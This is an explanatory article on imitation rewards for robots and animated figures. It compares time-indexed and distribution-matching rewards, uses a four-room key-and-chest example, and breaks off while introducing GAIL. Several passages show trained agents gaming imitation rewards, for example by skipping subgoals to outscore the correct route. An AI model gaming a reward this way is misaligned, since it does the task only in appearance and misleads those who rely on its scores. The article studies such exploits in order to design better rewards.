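# Time-indexed and distribution-matching imitation rewards, and how agents exploit each

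## Imitation by reward, and a four-room example

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or an animated figure, learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. In one approach, a program scores how closely the agent's behaviour matches a recording, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise that score. The score is called an *imitation reward*, and it is used in place of a *task reward*, which would measure success at the task itself.

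Imitation rewards differ in how they measure agreement with a demonstration. A *time-indexed* reward compares the agent at step t with the recording at step t, or at the same fraction of its length, so an agent that does everything right but more slowly than the demonstrator can lose reward. A *distribution-matching* reward compares how often the agent and the demonstrator were in each situation over the whole run. Because order doesn't affect this reward, an agent can collect all of it by doing the right things in a useless order.

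### Learning from a recording

The *state* of an environment is its situation at one moment. For a robot arm that must pick up a block and place it at a target, the state consists of the positions, rotations and velocities of the arm and the block. At each timestep the agent chooses an *action*, here a movement of the gripper or a command to open or close it, and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

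Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

All this requires a reward, which is often unavailable. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the block-moving task in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*. A natural reward would track the block's progress towards the target, but annotating that progress can be costly or impractical. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) call reward design tedious, especially when the agent must complete subgoals in a strict order. A recording of somebody doing the task correctly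 may be much easier to get.

Such a recording is a *demonstration*, a sequence of states or video frames for the agent to imitate. The obvious approach is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's actions. It fits a policy to pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there. Behaviour cloning is known to be fragile, because a small error can carry the agent into states that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no training examples and makes further errors. It also needs the actions, which a video does not contain. A person who guides a robot's arm by hand can record joint torques along with joint angles, but a camera pointed at a human hand records no torques.

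Even a full record of actions may be useless to a different body. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the case of a robot with a low speed limit that has to imitate a faster one. The slow robot cannot reproduce the fast robot's actions, though it may well be able to pass through the same states. An imitation reward asks for no more than that. It scores the states, and the agent finds its own actions by practice. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, draw their boundary in the same place: they keep the term "learning from demonstrations" for methods that derive a reward from recorded states, and set behaviour cloning aside. (Usage elsewhere is loose, and other writers use the term for the very methods that need actions.)

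### Frame distance and alignment

To compute resemblance, a program first needs a way to compare single moments. A *frame distance* c(s, s′) is a nonnegative number that measures how much an agent state or image s differs from a demonstration state or image s′. For states that consist of a few coordinates, Euclidean distance may be enough. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. For video, a neural network usually turns each image into a list of numbers first, and the program then measures the distance between lists.

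The choice of frame distance can determine whether training works at all. When Huey and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to raise its arms, standard image networks gave such noisy distances that training failed with every matching rule they used. They had to train their own network to predict the figure's joint positions from an image, and then measured the distance between predictions. Because a poor frame distance can cause failure independently of the matching rule, an experiment that compares matching rules has to hold the frame distance fixed.

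With a frame distance in hand, most of the rewards that matter here take one form, which Dong and colleagues write out for a whole class of methods:

r(s_i) = −Σ_j w_ij c(s_i, s_j)

Here s_i is the agent's state at step i, and the sum runs over the demonstration states s_j. The weight w_ij, which is zero or greater, sets how much the distance between agent frame i and demonstration frame j counts. Because of the minus sign, the best possible reward is zero, which the agent gets when its state matches every demonstration frame that has a positive weight.

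The table of weights, with a row for each agent frame and a column for each demonstration frame, is the *alignment*. The same behavior can earn different rewards under different alignments. Suppose a demonstration has three frames and the agent's current frame is at distances 4, 0 and 1 from them. The agent earns −4 if all the weight is on the first frame, 0 if it is all on the second, and −5/3 if it is spread evenly.

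The rewards differ chiefly in which alignments they allow. A strict time-indexed reward fixes the table in advance, with ones where i = j and zeros elsewhere. The most permissive rule puts all of a row's weight on the nearest demonstration frame, wherever it falls in the recording. Optimal transport matches the mass of one distribution to that of another with the smallest total distance, and it can fill in the whole table at once so that every demonstration frame receives its share of the weight. Dynamic time warping also minimizes total distance, but only over alignments that never run backwards in either sequence. Dong and colleagues classify such methods by how they approximate closeness to the demonstration and whether they take the order of the states into account, and their experiments vary these two factors separately.

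Some imitation rewards have no explicit table. In adversarial imitation, which Li and colleagues review at length, a second network learns to distinguish short snippets of the agent's motion from snippets of the recordings, and the agent earns reward when the network cannot tell its snippets from the recorded ones. This also rewards matching distributions, and it needs no alignment in time. But the weighted form is easier to analyse, because on a small example anyone can fill in the table by hand and read off what each behaviour earns.

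### What counts as an exploit

An *exploit* is behaviour that earns more imitation reward than other available behaviour that does the task better. If a robot is too weak to lift the block, leaving it on the table is not an exploit, because lifting it is not an available behaviour.

The definition follows a more formal one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a true reward and a proxy, a stand-in that the learner optimises in its place. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

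J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes, though it gives equal scores to some that the owner ranks differently.

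A reward that fails to separate a success from a failure gives them the same return, and a tie alone does not make a pair hackable. With imitation rewards, however, a tie easily leads to an exploit. If a flawless success and a flawless failure earn the same return, then a success with one clumsy step, which loses a little reward, earns less than the flawless failure. A learner takes many clumsy steps in the middle of training.

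Hackability is too common to distinguish good imitation rewards from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that increase in different directions must rank some pair of nearby points in opposite orders. For a finite set of policies, however, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their second theorem, which shows that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

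These theorems cover finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. An alignment may depend on the whole trajectory, so the definition carries over to imitation rewards more safely than the theorems do. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable pair does not guarantee that a learner will find the bad policy, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. The useful questions are which behaviours a reward misranks and how easily an agent learns them.

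An agent can also fail under a reward that has no exploit. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward can rank every output of a language model correctly and still make training extremely slow. This happens when the outputs the model is likely to produce all receive nearly the same reward, which makes the training objective almost flat. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises the bound tenfold. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if mediocre outputs are likelier than excellent ones at the start, training can settle around the mediocre ones for an arbitrarily long time, even when the reward is exactly right. Both proofs concern models that produce one complete output and receive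 one reward for it, so the rates need not hold for a robot that earns reward at every step. The distinction between a reward that can be exploited and one that is hard to learn from still applies to such a robot.

We can tell the two failures apart by comparing the imitation return of the bad trajectory the agent learned with that of a good one it could have followed. If the bad trajectory has the higher return, the reward has an exploit, and better training will only make the agent more likely to use it. If the good one has the higher return, the problem is in the learning.

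A case from Huey and colleagues shows why apparent exploits are worth checking. In a simulated task called Stick-Push, a robot arm must grasp a stick and then push a bottle with it. One of their agents went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. They attributed this to a local minimum, a poor solution that small changes don't improve. When they started from a differently trained policy, the same reward produced an agent that picked up the stick first.

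### Four rooms, a key and a chest

An invented environment with the same structure as Stick-Push is small enough to do the sums by hand. Four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring, with D opening back onto A. At each timestep the agent moves to a neighbouring room or stays put. The agent picks up a key on entering B, and its task is to take the key to a locked chest in D. The demonstration is A, B, C, D.

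The frame distance is the smallest number of doorways between two rooms. It is 0 for a room and itself, 1 for neighbours, and 2 for the opposite pairs, A with C and B with D. A frame shows only the room, so an agent in D looks the same with or without the key. This limitation is deliberate and fairly realistic. Huey and colleagues suspect that their image distances respond more to the broad motion of the robot arm than to details such as whether the gripper lines up with the object.

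Three behaviours are enough to bring out the differences between rewards. Each starts in A and lasts four steps.

| Behaviour | Rooms visited | Has the key on first reaching D? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| Reverse route | A, D, C, B | No |
| Shortcut | A, D, D, D | No |

The reverse route takes the agent through all four rooms, but it passes the chest before it has the key and ends in B with the key but no time to use it. (This resembles a larger example by Huey and colleagues, in which one learner goes clockwise round a grid and another counter-clockwise.) The shortcut takes the agent through the door from A to D, where it waits beside a chest it cannot open. In both cases the agent reaches D without visiting B first. No single frame shows this failure, because D is a good room to be in. The frame distance does not depend on whether the agent has already visited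 B, so a reward of the weighted form can reflect the failure only through the alignment.

A change of speed can be harmless. An agent that spends two steps in each room, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D, still opens the chest, as the demonstrator did. In real recordings, the pace often depends on who happened to hold the controls. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, observe that novice operators hesitate and pause where experienced ones do not, and that moving a robot through a remote-control interface is slower than moving a gripper by hand. They kept the paths of the demonstrations, replaced the timing, and trained a robot on the result. It stacked cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default policy, and both succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Changing the speed can do harm when timing is part of the task, as when a robot has to catch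 a ball. Motors also limit how fast a robot can move, and some movements must be slow to be precise.

For tasks like the four rooms, the reward should stay the same under harmless changes of speed and fall when the order changes. Huey and colleagues split the order condition into two requirements. A trajectory that completes the subgoals in the right order should earn more total reward than one that completes them in the wrong order, and a trajectory that completes more subgoals should earn more than one that completes fewer. The reverse route violates the first requirement, and the shortcut, which skips B and C, violates the second.

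Even a reward that met the target would be stricter than the task. The route A, B, A, D also brings the key to the chest in four steps, and it never enters C. A single demonstration doesn't show that B is essential and C is incidental, so a reward built from that demonstration alone will tend to be lower for an agent that skips C, even if the agent completes the task. This restricts the agent, but it is not an exploit, because the demonstrated route earns more and does the task equally well. In the four-room example, a reward meets the target if an agent loses nothing by moving slowly through A, B, C and D, and if the reverse route and the shortcut both earn less than the demonstrated route.

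## Rewarding a match at each timestep, and what happens when speeds differ

A time-indexed reward makes order matter by tying each demonstration frame to one moment of the run. Its best-known form comes from the computer animation paper *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which used it to teach simulated figures to run, kick and do backflips. Roboticists still train humanoids and four-legged robots with similar rewards.

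### How DeepMimic scores a pose

Peng and colleagues started from clips of recorded human movement, each about half a second to five seconds long. Artists supplied the poses for a dinosaur and a dragon. A clip gives a target pose for each timestep but no forces, so the policy has to learn the forces by practice. It chooses a target angle for every joint thirty times a second, and a low-level controller converts the angles into torques.

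After each step, a program looks up the reference pose for that time and compares it with the figure's pose in four respects:

pose = exp(−2 Σ_j ‖q̂_j ⊖ q_j‖²)

velocity = exp(−0.1 Σ_j ‖v̂_j − v_j‖²)

hands and feet = exp(−40 Σ_e ‖p̂_e − p_e‖²)

centre of mass = exp(−10 ‖p̂_c − p_c‖²)

A hat marks the reference. The orientation of joint j is q_j, and ⊖ gives the angle in radians between two orientations. The joint's angular velocity is v_j, p_e is the position in metres of a hand or foot, and p_c is the position of the centre of mass. The imitation reward is a weighted sum:

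r = 0.65 · pose + 0.1 · velocity + 0.15 · hands and feet + 0.1 · centre of mass

Each exponential lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so a perfect match earns 1 per step. In the alignment table, all the weight is on the diagonal. The exponential makes the penalty level off as errors grow. A single foot 10 centimetres out of place lowers the hands-and-feet term to about 0.67. At 30 centimetres the term is 0.03, so further error can barely lower it.

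Lateness counts as error in the same way. Suppose a figure reproduces a walk of one metre per second perfectly, but half a second late. Its centre of mass is half a metre behind the reference, which cuts the centre-of-mass term to 0.08, and its legs are in the wrong part of the stride.

When the figure also had a task to perform, Peng and colleagues gave the imitation reward a weight of 0.7 and the task reward a weight of 0.3. The task reward was necessary when the goal varied from trial to trial. In a baseball pitching task with a randomly placed target, a figure trained only on the imitation reward hit the target in 5% of trials, compared with 75% for one trained on both rewards.

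### Why the policy needs a clock

Under a time-indexed reward, the value of a pose depends on when the agent adopts it, which a policy based only on the current state can't take into account. If the demonstration in the four rooms ran A, B, A, D, the agent should leave A for B at the start and leave A for D two steps later, but a policy whose only input is the current room has to treat both visits to A alike.

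Peng and colleagues therefore added a *phase variable* φ to the policy's observations. It runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, and for a repeating motion such as walking it resets to 0 after each cycle. It advances linearly with time, whatever the figure is doing. They list this fixed rate as a limitation of their method because it gives the policy little freedom to adjust its timing, and they suggest that a more flexible phase could make recoveries from a push look more natural.

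A single phase also assumes a single timeline. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica et al., 2022) notes that the method suits individual clips but may not scale to collections of unsynchronised clips. The researchers made their demonstrations by carrying a small four-legged robot through each motion by hand. The trained robot's trajectories were so misaligned with these demonstrations that the researchers used dynamic time warping to measure the resemblance.

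### Starting in the middle and stopping early

The reward alone was not enough to teach the more acrobatic skills. Until it learns to land, a figure that always starts a backflip from standing earns less reward by jumping than by staying on the ground. It is also unlikely to complete a full rotation by chance and discover the reward for a flip. Peng and colleagues therefore started each training episode at a random point in the clip, with the body already in the recorded pose. Some episodes began in mid-air, so the policy practised the landing before it had mastered the take-off.

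They also used *early termination*. If the head or torso touches the ground, the episode ends and the figure earns nothing for the remaining time. Without this rule, much of the early training data would come from a figure struggling on the floor.

To measure what each device contributed, they removed one at a time. Returns below are fractions of the maximum.

| Skill | No early termination | No random starts | Both devices |
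|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

Without early termination, a figure could learn to lie on the ground and mime the motion there. The backflip policy trained without random starts never learned to turn over in the air, and made a small hop backwards instead. The real flip has the higher return, so by the test in the previous section the hop is a failure of learning, not an exploit. The two returns differ by only 0.06, however, and someone who watched only the training curves could easily miss the difference.

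### The same reward on current robots

*CopyQuad* (Danesh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot from single side-view videos of animals, including a walking dog and a trotting horse. The phase at time t is (t mod T)/T, where T is the length of the clip. The policy receives the sine and cosine of the phase, which avoids a jump at the end of the cycle. Exponential reward terms compare joint angles, foot positions and body motion with the reference at the current phase. The method also uses random starting phases and early termination, though here episodes end when the pose strays too far from the reference. All five behaviours worked on the physical robot without further training.

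Drolet, Arenz and Peters (2026), in *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization*, used a reward of the same style for dancing, fighting and walking on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their reward included the robot's velocity but not its position on the floor. Danesh and colleagues likewise compare the body's forward speed and height but not how far it has travelled. With such a reward, a robot that has fallen behind can earn the full amount again without making up the distance, but only once its limbs are back in time with the reference motion. However, position terms are still in use, as in *MimicAll* (2026), which combines exponential terms for position, orientation and velocity in one tracker for several humanoids.

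Trackers of this kind can follow the reference with very little delay. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a humanoid's hands lagged the reference by about 20 milliseconds, or one control step, when the policy could see the next 0.64 seconds of motion. If the agent can keep up this well, rewarding it for matching the reference at fixed times does little harm.

### Comparing equal fractions

Strict step-by-step comparison requires two sequences of the same length. The segment-matching rule of Dong and colleagues relaxes this. If the agent's run has T steps and the demonstration has T_e frames, the rule cuts the demonstration into T consecutive segments of nearly equal size and compares step t with segment t only. Let q be the whole number of times that T goes into T_e, and l the remainder. Segment t then runs from frame a_t to frame b_t, where

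a_t = (t − 1)q + 1 + min(t − 1, l)

b_t = tq + min(t, l)

With ten frames and four steps, q and l are both 2, and the segments contain 3, 3, 2 and 2 frames. The reward at step t is the negative distance to the nearest frame in that step's segment, so small timing differences within a segment do not lower the reward.

The rule works well for an agent that is uniformly faster than the demonstrator. If the demonstration is A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D and the agent finishes in four steps, each step has a segment of two frames, and the route A, B, C, D matches perfectly. The rule works less well for a slower agent. When the run has more steps than the demonstration has frames, the rule compares the first T_e steps with one frame each and all later steps with the final frame, so it no longer compares equal fractions of the run and the demonstration. Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent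 moves at about the expert's speed, and TemporalOT, a restricted form of optimal transport, rests on the same assumption.

### What a slow agent earns

The four rooms show how much depends on that assumption. Give the agent one point for each step at which its room matches the reference, and nothing otherwise. (DeepMimic's exponentials approach this score as their tolerance shrinks.)

When the agent moves at the demonstrator's speed, the reward ranks these three behaviours as it should. The demonstrated route A, B, C, D earns 4 out of 4. The reverse route A, D, C, B matches only at A and C, so it earns 2. The shortcut A, D, D, D also earns 2, because it matches only at the first and last steps.

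Now suppose the agent needs two steps per room and has eight steps in all. The four-frame demonstration ends halfway through those steps, and the reference stays at D from then on.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A | B | C | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Correct route | A | A | B | B | C | C | D | D | 3 |
| Shortcut | A | A | D | D | D | D | D | D | 6 |

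The agent can exploit this reward by standing beside the chest without the key, which earns twice as much as the correct route of fetching the key and opening the chest.

Because the slow agent lags behind the reference, it reaches B when the reference is already at C, and reaches C when the reference is at D. Both rooms are correct, but the agent enters them too late to score. It can catch up only by skipping something, and it loses no points by skipping B and C because neither would have earned it any.

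Changing the weights of the steps doesn't help, because the shortcut scores at every step where the correct route does (1, 7 and 8) and also at steps 4, 5 and 6. It therefore earns more under any positive weights, including those from a discount factor. The shortcut also earns more under a graded distance, where the agent loses one point for each doorway between its room and the reference: the correct route earns −6 and the shortcut −2. The exploit doesn't depend on the long wait at D either. With a cut-off after four steps, the correct route earns 1 point and the shortcut 2.

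The gap widens with the length of the demonstration. In a ring of twenty rooms, with the last next to the first, an agent moving at half speed earns 3 points out of 40 for following the correct route, because it matches the demonstration only in its first step and its two steps in the last room. It would earn 22 by going straight from the first room to the last.

### Slowness, pauses and impossible timing

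The agent in the example is slow by a constant factor, which is the easiest temporal misalignment to correct. If we know the factor, we can stretch the reference to A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D before comparing. The correct route then earns 8 and the shortcut earns 4. Some controllers have this adjustment built in. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a policy that observes a time index and a whole segment of planned motion. The reward compares the robot with the plan at the indexed point, and an operator can change the robot's speed at run time by changing how the index advances.

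Stretching the reference fails when the delay falls in one place. Suppose the door out of A sticks, so that the agent spends five steps there and then moves at normal speed. The correct route is A, A, A, A, A, B, C, D, which matches the stretched reference at steps 1, 2 and 8, for 3 points. If the agent goes straight to D when the door opens, it matches at steps 1, 2, 7 and 8, for 4 points. The total length is right, but the pause makes the agent on the correct route reach B, C and D later than the reference does, so skipping again scores higher.

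Pauses in the demonstration are easier to handle than pauses in the agent's run because someone can remove them beforehand. To retime their robot demonstrations, Moon and colleagues first measured progress along each recorded path as a running total of the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. That total doesn't grow while the robot stands still, so an operator's hesitation adds no length to the path. A delay during the agent's run is harder to foresee, since it may come from a stuck door or a heavy load.

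In other cases, no policy could keep to the schedule. A person's arm may move faster than a robot's motors allow, so the robot falls behind however well it has learned. One remedy is to alter the reference before training. *PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) converts human motion into humanoid motion using an optimisation that penalises joint angles and speeds beyond 98% of the robot's mechanical limits. On the G1, this penalty raised the share of frames within those limits from 95.9% to 100%.

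Some physical mismatches are less serious. Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid to imitate motions recorded on Earth under lunar gravity, where a body takes longer to fall. The cartwheel's return fell from 0.804 in their main results, under normal gravity, to 0.688, while the spinkick's rose from 0.748 to 0.792. Most of their figures come from single training runs, so the small rise may be chance, but evidently a policy can sometimes compensate for a considerable change in the physics.

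### Ending early, and scoring fewer frames

At equal speeds, early termination is a remedy for skipping because it cuts off an agent that strays from the reference. Suppose an episode in the four rooms ends whenever the agent is more than one doorway from the reference. An agent on the shortcut enters D at step 2, when the reference is in B on the opposite side of the ring, so the episode ends.

At half speed the same rule has the reverse effect. The agent on the correct route is still in B at step 4, when the reference reaches D, so its episode ends with a single point. An agent on the shortcut is never more than one doorway from the reference and keeps all six points. Termination on distance penalises lag more severely than the reward does. DeepMimic's original rule, which ends the episode when the figure falls, doesn't have this side effect, but it doesn't prevent skipping either.

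Another approach is to score fewer frames. In *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a G1 robot to vary a single recorded motion, for instance by jumping further than the person in the video. They chose a few *keyframes* by hand, such as the start, take-off and landing, and moved some of them to new positions. The robot earns reward for its position in the world only at the keyframes, but a separate reward for its joint configuration applies at every step, so it still has to move like the demonstrator in between.

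Keyframes can also let an agent skip incidental parts of a demonstration. If the agent earned one point each for being in B at step 2 and in D at step 4, and nothing else, the route A, B, A, D would correctly get full marks, although it never enters C. But each keyframe is still tied to a timestep. An agent that follows the correct route at half speed is in A at step 2 and in B at step 4, so it earns nothing, while the shortcut earns a point for D.

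### Letting the clock vary

Huang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about their own robot. They identified the fixed rate of the phase as a main limit on how far it could adapt, and in a second stage of training they made the rate something the policy chooses. In the first stage, the phase advances by a constant Δφ at every step, equal to the timestep divided by the length of the clip. In the second, a new network called the *phase adapter* observes the robot and outputs a correction δ, so that the phase advances by

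Δφ + δ

A second new network, the *tracking adapter*, corrects the robot's movements to suit the new pace. Its correction is multiplied by δ, so the correction is zero when the clock runs at its normal rate. Both adapters learn from the same rewards as before, while the original tracking policy stays frozen.

The correction can't be lower than −0.75Δφ, so the clock never runs slower than a quarter of its normal rate. The printed upper limit is φ, presumably a misprint for Δφ, which would allow up to double speed. In practice, the robot stretched the time in the air for longer jumps and made smaller adjustments for shorter ones, mostly around the landing.

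In simulation, the second stage cut the average position error at the keyframes from 200 to 95 millimetres. The success rate hardly changed: it rose from 85.7% to 86.8% overall and fell from 75.2% to 74.2% on the harder variations. The test was lenient, though, since an attempt failed only if its average error exceeded a metre at some keyframe. On the physical robot, the harder long jumps succeeded in 5 of 6 attempts, up from 2 of 6 without the adapters.

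When Huang and colleagues added a variable clock to a DeepMimic-style tracker with position rewards at every step, success fell from 85.1% to 81.4% and the keyframe error rose from 134 to 183 millimetres. Training the tracking policy along with the adapters, instead of freezing it, also made the results worse. They suspect that a varying phase makes the optimisation harder.

Giving the agent control of the clock creates another risk. If it could stop the reference altogether, it could hold the reference at A, stay there too, and collect all 8 of the 8 possible points. A minimum rate of one quarter prevents this, but the agent could still earn 8 points over eight steps by spending four in A and then four in B. That is as much as the correct route earns at half speed, even though the agent never reaches the chest. Keyframe rewards reduce the incentive to go slowly, because a slower agent reaches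 fewer keyframes in a given time.

Hidaka, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid*, met this problem in a real training set-up. Their robot moves a heavy box by rocking it from corner to corner, as people do with a wardrobe. At first the reference was a swing of the box to left and right on a four-second clock. This was good enough for discovering the gait with a 4-kilogram box. A heavier box tended to stall, however, and the clock ran on, so that the reference called for a turn the box was in no position to make. They replaced time with the distance x that the box had travelled from its starting point x₀:

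ψ_ref(x) = 18° · sin(2π(x − x₀) / 0.20 m)

The target angle now changes sign every 10 centimetres of progress. The reference stops when the box stops and runs backwards when the box slides back.

With this change, a robot could earn the full angle-matching reward by leaving the box where it was. Hidaka and colleagues therefore multiplied that reward by the box's forward speed, so the robot earns nothing from it while the box is stationary. They counted backward motion as zero and capped the speed at 0.15 metres per second. The policy learned its own tempo, taking 0.68 seconds per full cycle with the 4-kilogram box and 0.97 seconds with a 14.9-kilogram one.

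With the heavier box, the progress-based policy covered 4.12 metres in 20 seconds of simulation and completed every episode. A policy on the four-second clock covered 0.84 metres. On a 1.1-second clock, a policy trained further from an earlier gait covered 1.51 metres. One trained from scratch covered 4.83 metres, but the box toppled 963 times across 256 parallel simulations. These policies had different training histories, which weakens the comparison. Hidaka and colleagues tried to correct for this by continuing to train one policy under each kind of reference, but the gait was lost in both cases. Their results suggest that a progress-based reference helps with a heavy load, but don't isolate its effect.

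A reference that follows progress requires a way to measure that progress. The physical robot couldn't measure the position of the box, so the real trials went back to a clock with a 1.4-second cycle. The robot moved the box more than a metre in all five trials, but each ended in a safety stop when the robot tilted too far.

A rule, rather than the policy, can also control when the clock stops. In *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (2026), a program finds the demonstration state nearest to the robot and compares that state's time with a virtual clock. If the robot is behind the clock by more than a set amount, the clock stops and the robot explores around the demonstration until it makes progress again.

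### Tracking a trajectory and following a path

Control engineers drew a similar distinction long before these robots. In *trajectory tracking*, a system has to be at a given point at a given time. In *path following*, it has to stay on a geometric curve, and the time at which it reaches each point is left open. *PathTime-VLA* (2026), which applies the idea to robot policies, writes a planned motion as

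a(t) = X(s(t))

where X is the path and s(t) is the progress along it at time t. A tracking problem prescribes both X and s. In a path-following problem only X is given, and the controller chooses s.

The freedom to choose s can make a problem solvable that otherwise isn't. Aguiar, Hespanha and Kokotović, in *Path-Following for Non-Minimum Phase Systems Removes Performance Limitations*, studied systems that often respond to a command by first moving the wrong way. An aircraft that raises its nose to climb, for instance, can lose a little height first. For such systems there is a known lower bound on the tracking error, measured by its L2 norm:

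‖e‖₂ = (∫ |e(t)|² dt)^(1/2)

The bound holds even if control effort is not penalized, so stronger motors would not remove it. Aguiar and colleagues proved that the bound doesn't apply to path following.

This is because some of the system's internal motion becomes unstable if its output stays exactly on schedule. The controller has to stabilise this motion, which pulls the output off target. For a class of nonlinear systems, Aguiar and colleagues showed that the smallest possible tracking error equals the least control energy needed to stabilise the internal motion. When the timing is free, the controller can use it as an extra input to stabilise this motion and use its other inputs to stay on the path.

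They found that the advantage remains even if the system must also settle to a desired speed. This matters for imitation because, without a speed requirement, an agent could stand still and still count as following the path. The speed factor in Hidaka and colleagues' reward serves a similar purpose. The theorems apply to controllers for known systems and don't predict what a learning agent will find. However, they show that a body may be able to follow a demonstrated path closely but not on time, for reasons unrelated to its top speed.

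### When exact timing is right

In some tasks, the agent has to learn the timing as well as the motion. In Peng and colleagues' throwing task, the simulation releases the ball from the hand at a fixed moment. If a figure performs the pitch perfectly but a quarter of a second late, the ball is released in the middle of its wind-up. A reward that didn't penalize the delay would score the motion highly even though its timing made the throw fail.

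Matching the rhythm can also be the goal. In *MotionSkill*, Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how closely four simulated robots followed the cadence of a recorded walk that ran at 0.8 times its original rate for ten seconds and then at 1.2 times. When the controllers received the recording's phase at every step, the correlation between the robot's foot separation and the recording's was between 0.76 and 0.89. When they matched the phase once at the start and then used their own clocks, it was between −0.14 and 0.10. The controllers were already trained, so this is evidence for using the recording's phase as an input, not for any particular reward.

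Robots can match a recording's timing while walking different distances. Niu and colleagues also trained ten two-legged robots of very different sizes on one 20-second recording of a walk, keeping its timestamps but adapting the poses to each robot's limbs. All the robots finished every trial with between 52 and 61 changes of leading foot, but their average distances ranged from 1.14 to 12.04 metres.

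Many timed tasks have a deadline or a window instead of an exact schedule. In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026), an agent has to visit certain places at any time within set intervals. If the chest in room D locked permanently after eight steps, the slow agent on the correct route would still reach it in time, at step 7. But a reward that compared the agent with the four-step demonstration would give it 3 points and the shortcut 6.

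## Rewarding a match to the states visited, and what happens when order matters

A distribution-matching reward does not depend on when the agent reaches each state. The slow agent in the four rooms took the correct route but earned only 3 of 8 points because it kept arriving late. Under distribution matching, it earns the full reward because it spends a quarter of its time in each room, as the demonstrator did. But an agent on the reverse route also spends a quarter of its time in each room, so it earns the full reward too.

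### Shares of time

The *visit distribution* of a policy gives the share of time that an agent following it spends in each state. Theorists usually discount it, so that early visits count for more:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s)

Here Pr(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For a single run of T steps, the plain average is simpler:

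p(s) = (number of steps in s) / T

Zhu and colleagues call this a "bag of states", since it records which states occurred and how often, but not in what order. (The discounted version keeps a trace of the order, because an earlier visit gets a larger share.)

There is a good argument for matching visit distributions. If the task reward for being in state s is R(s), the expected return of a policy is

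J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ_s ρ_π(s) R(s)

The policy affects this formula only through its visit distribution, so an agent with the same visit distribution as the demonstrator earns the same return, even if R is unknown. However, this argument works only if the task reward depends on the current state alone, and in the four rooms the value of being in D depends on whether the agent has already been to B.

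Matching actions as well as states gives a stronger guarantee. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on a theorem that different policies have different discounted distributions over state-action pairs. An agent that matches the demonstrator's distribution exactly must therefore have copied the demonstrator's policy, including how it orders events. But the theorem covers only policies that choose each action based on the current state alone, and a video contains no actions to match.

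### Training a classifier to supply the reward

Ho and Ermon didn't aim for an exact match in practice. A handful of recordings covers few of the possible pairs, and exact matching would forbid the agent from entering any state that the recordings happened to miss. Their method, GAIL, instead trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to separate the agent's pairs from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s, a) lies between 0 and 1 and should be high for the agent's data. Training raises

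E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))]

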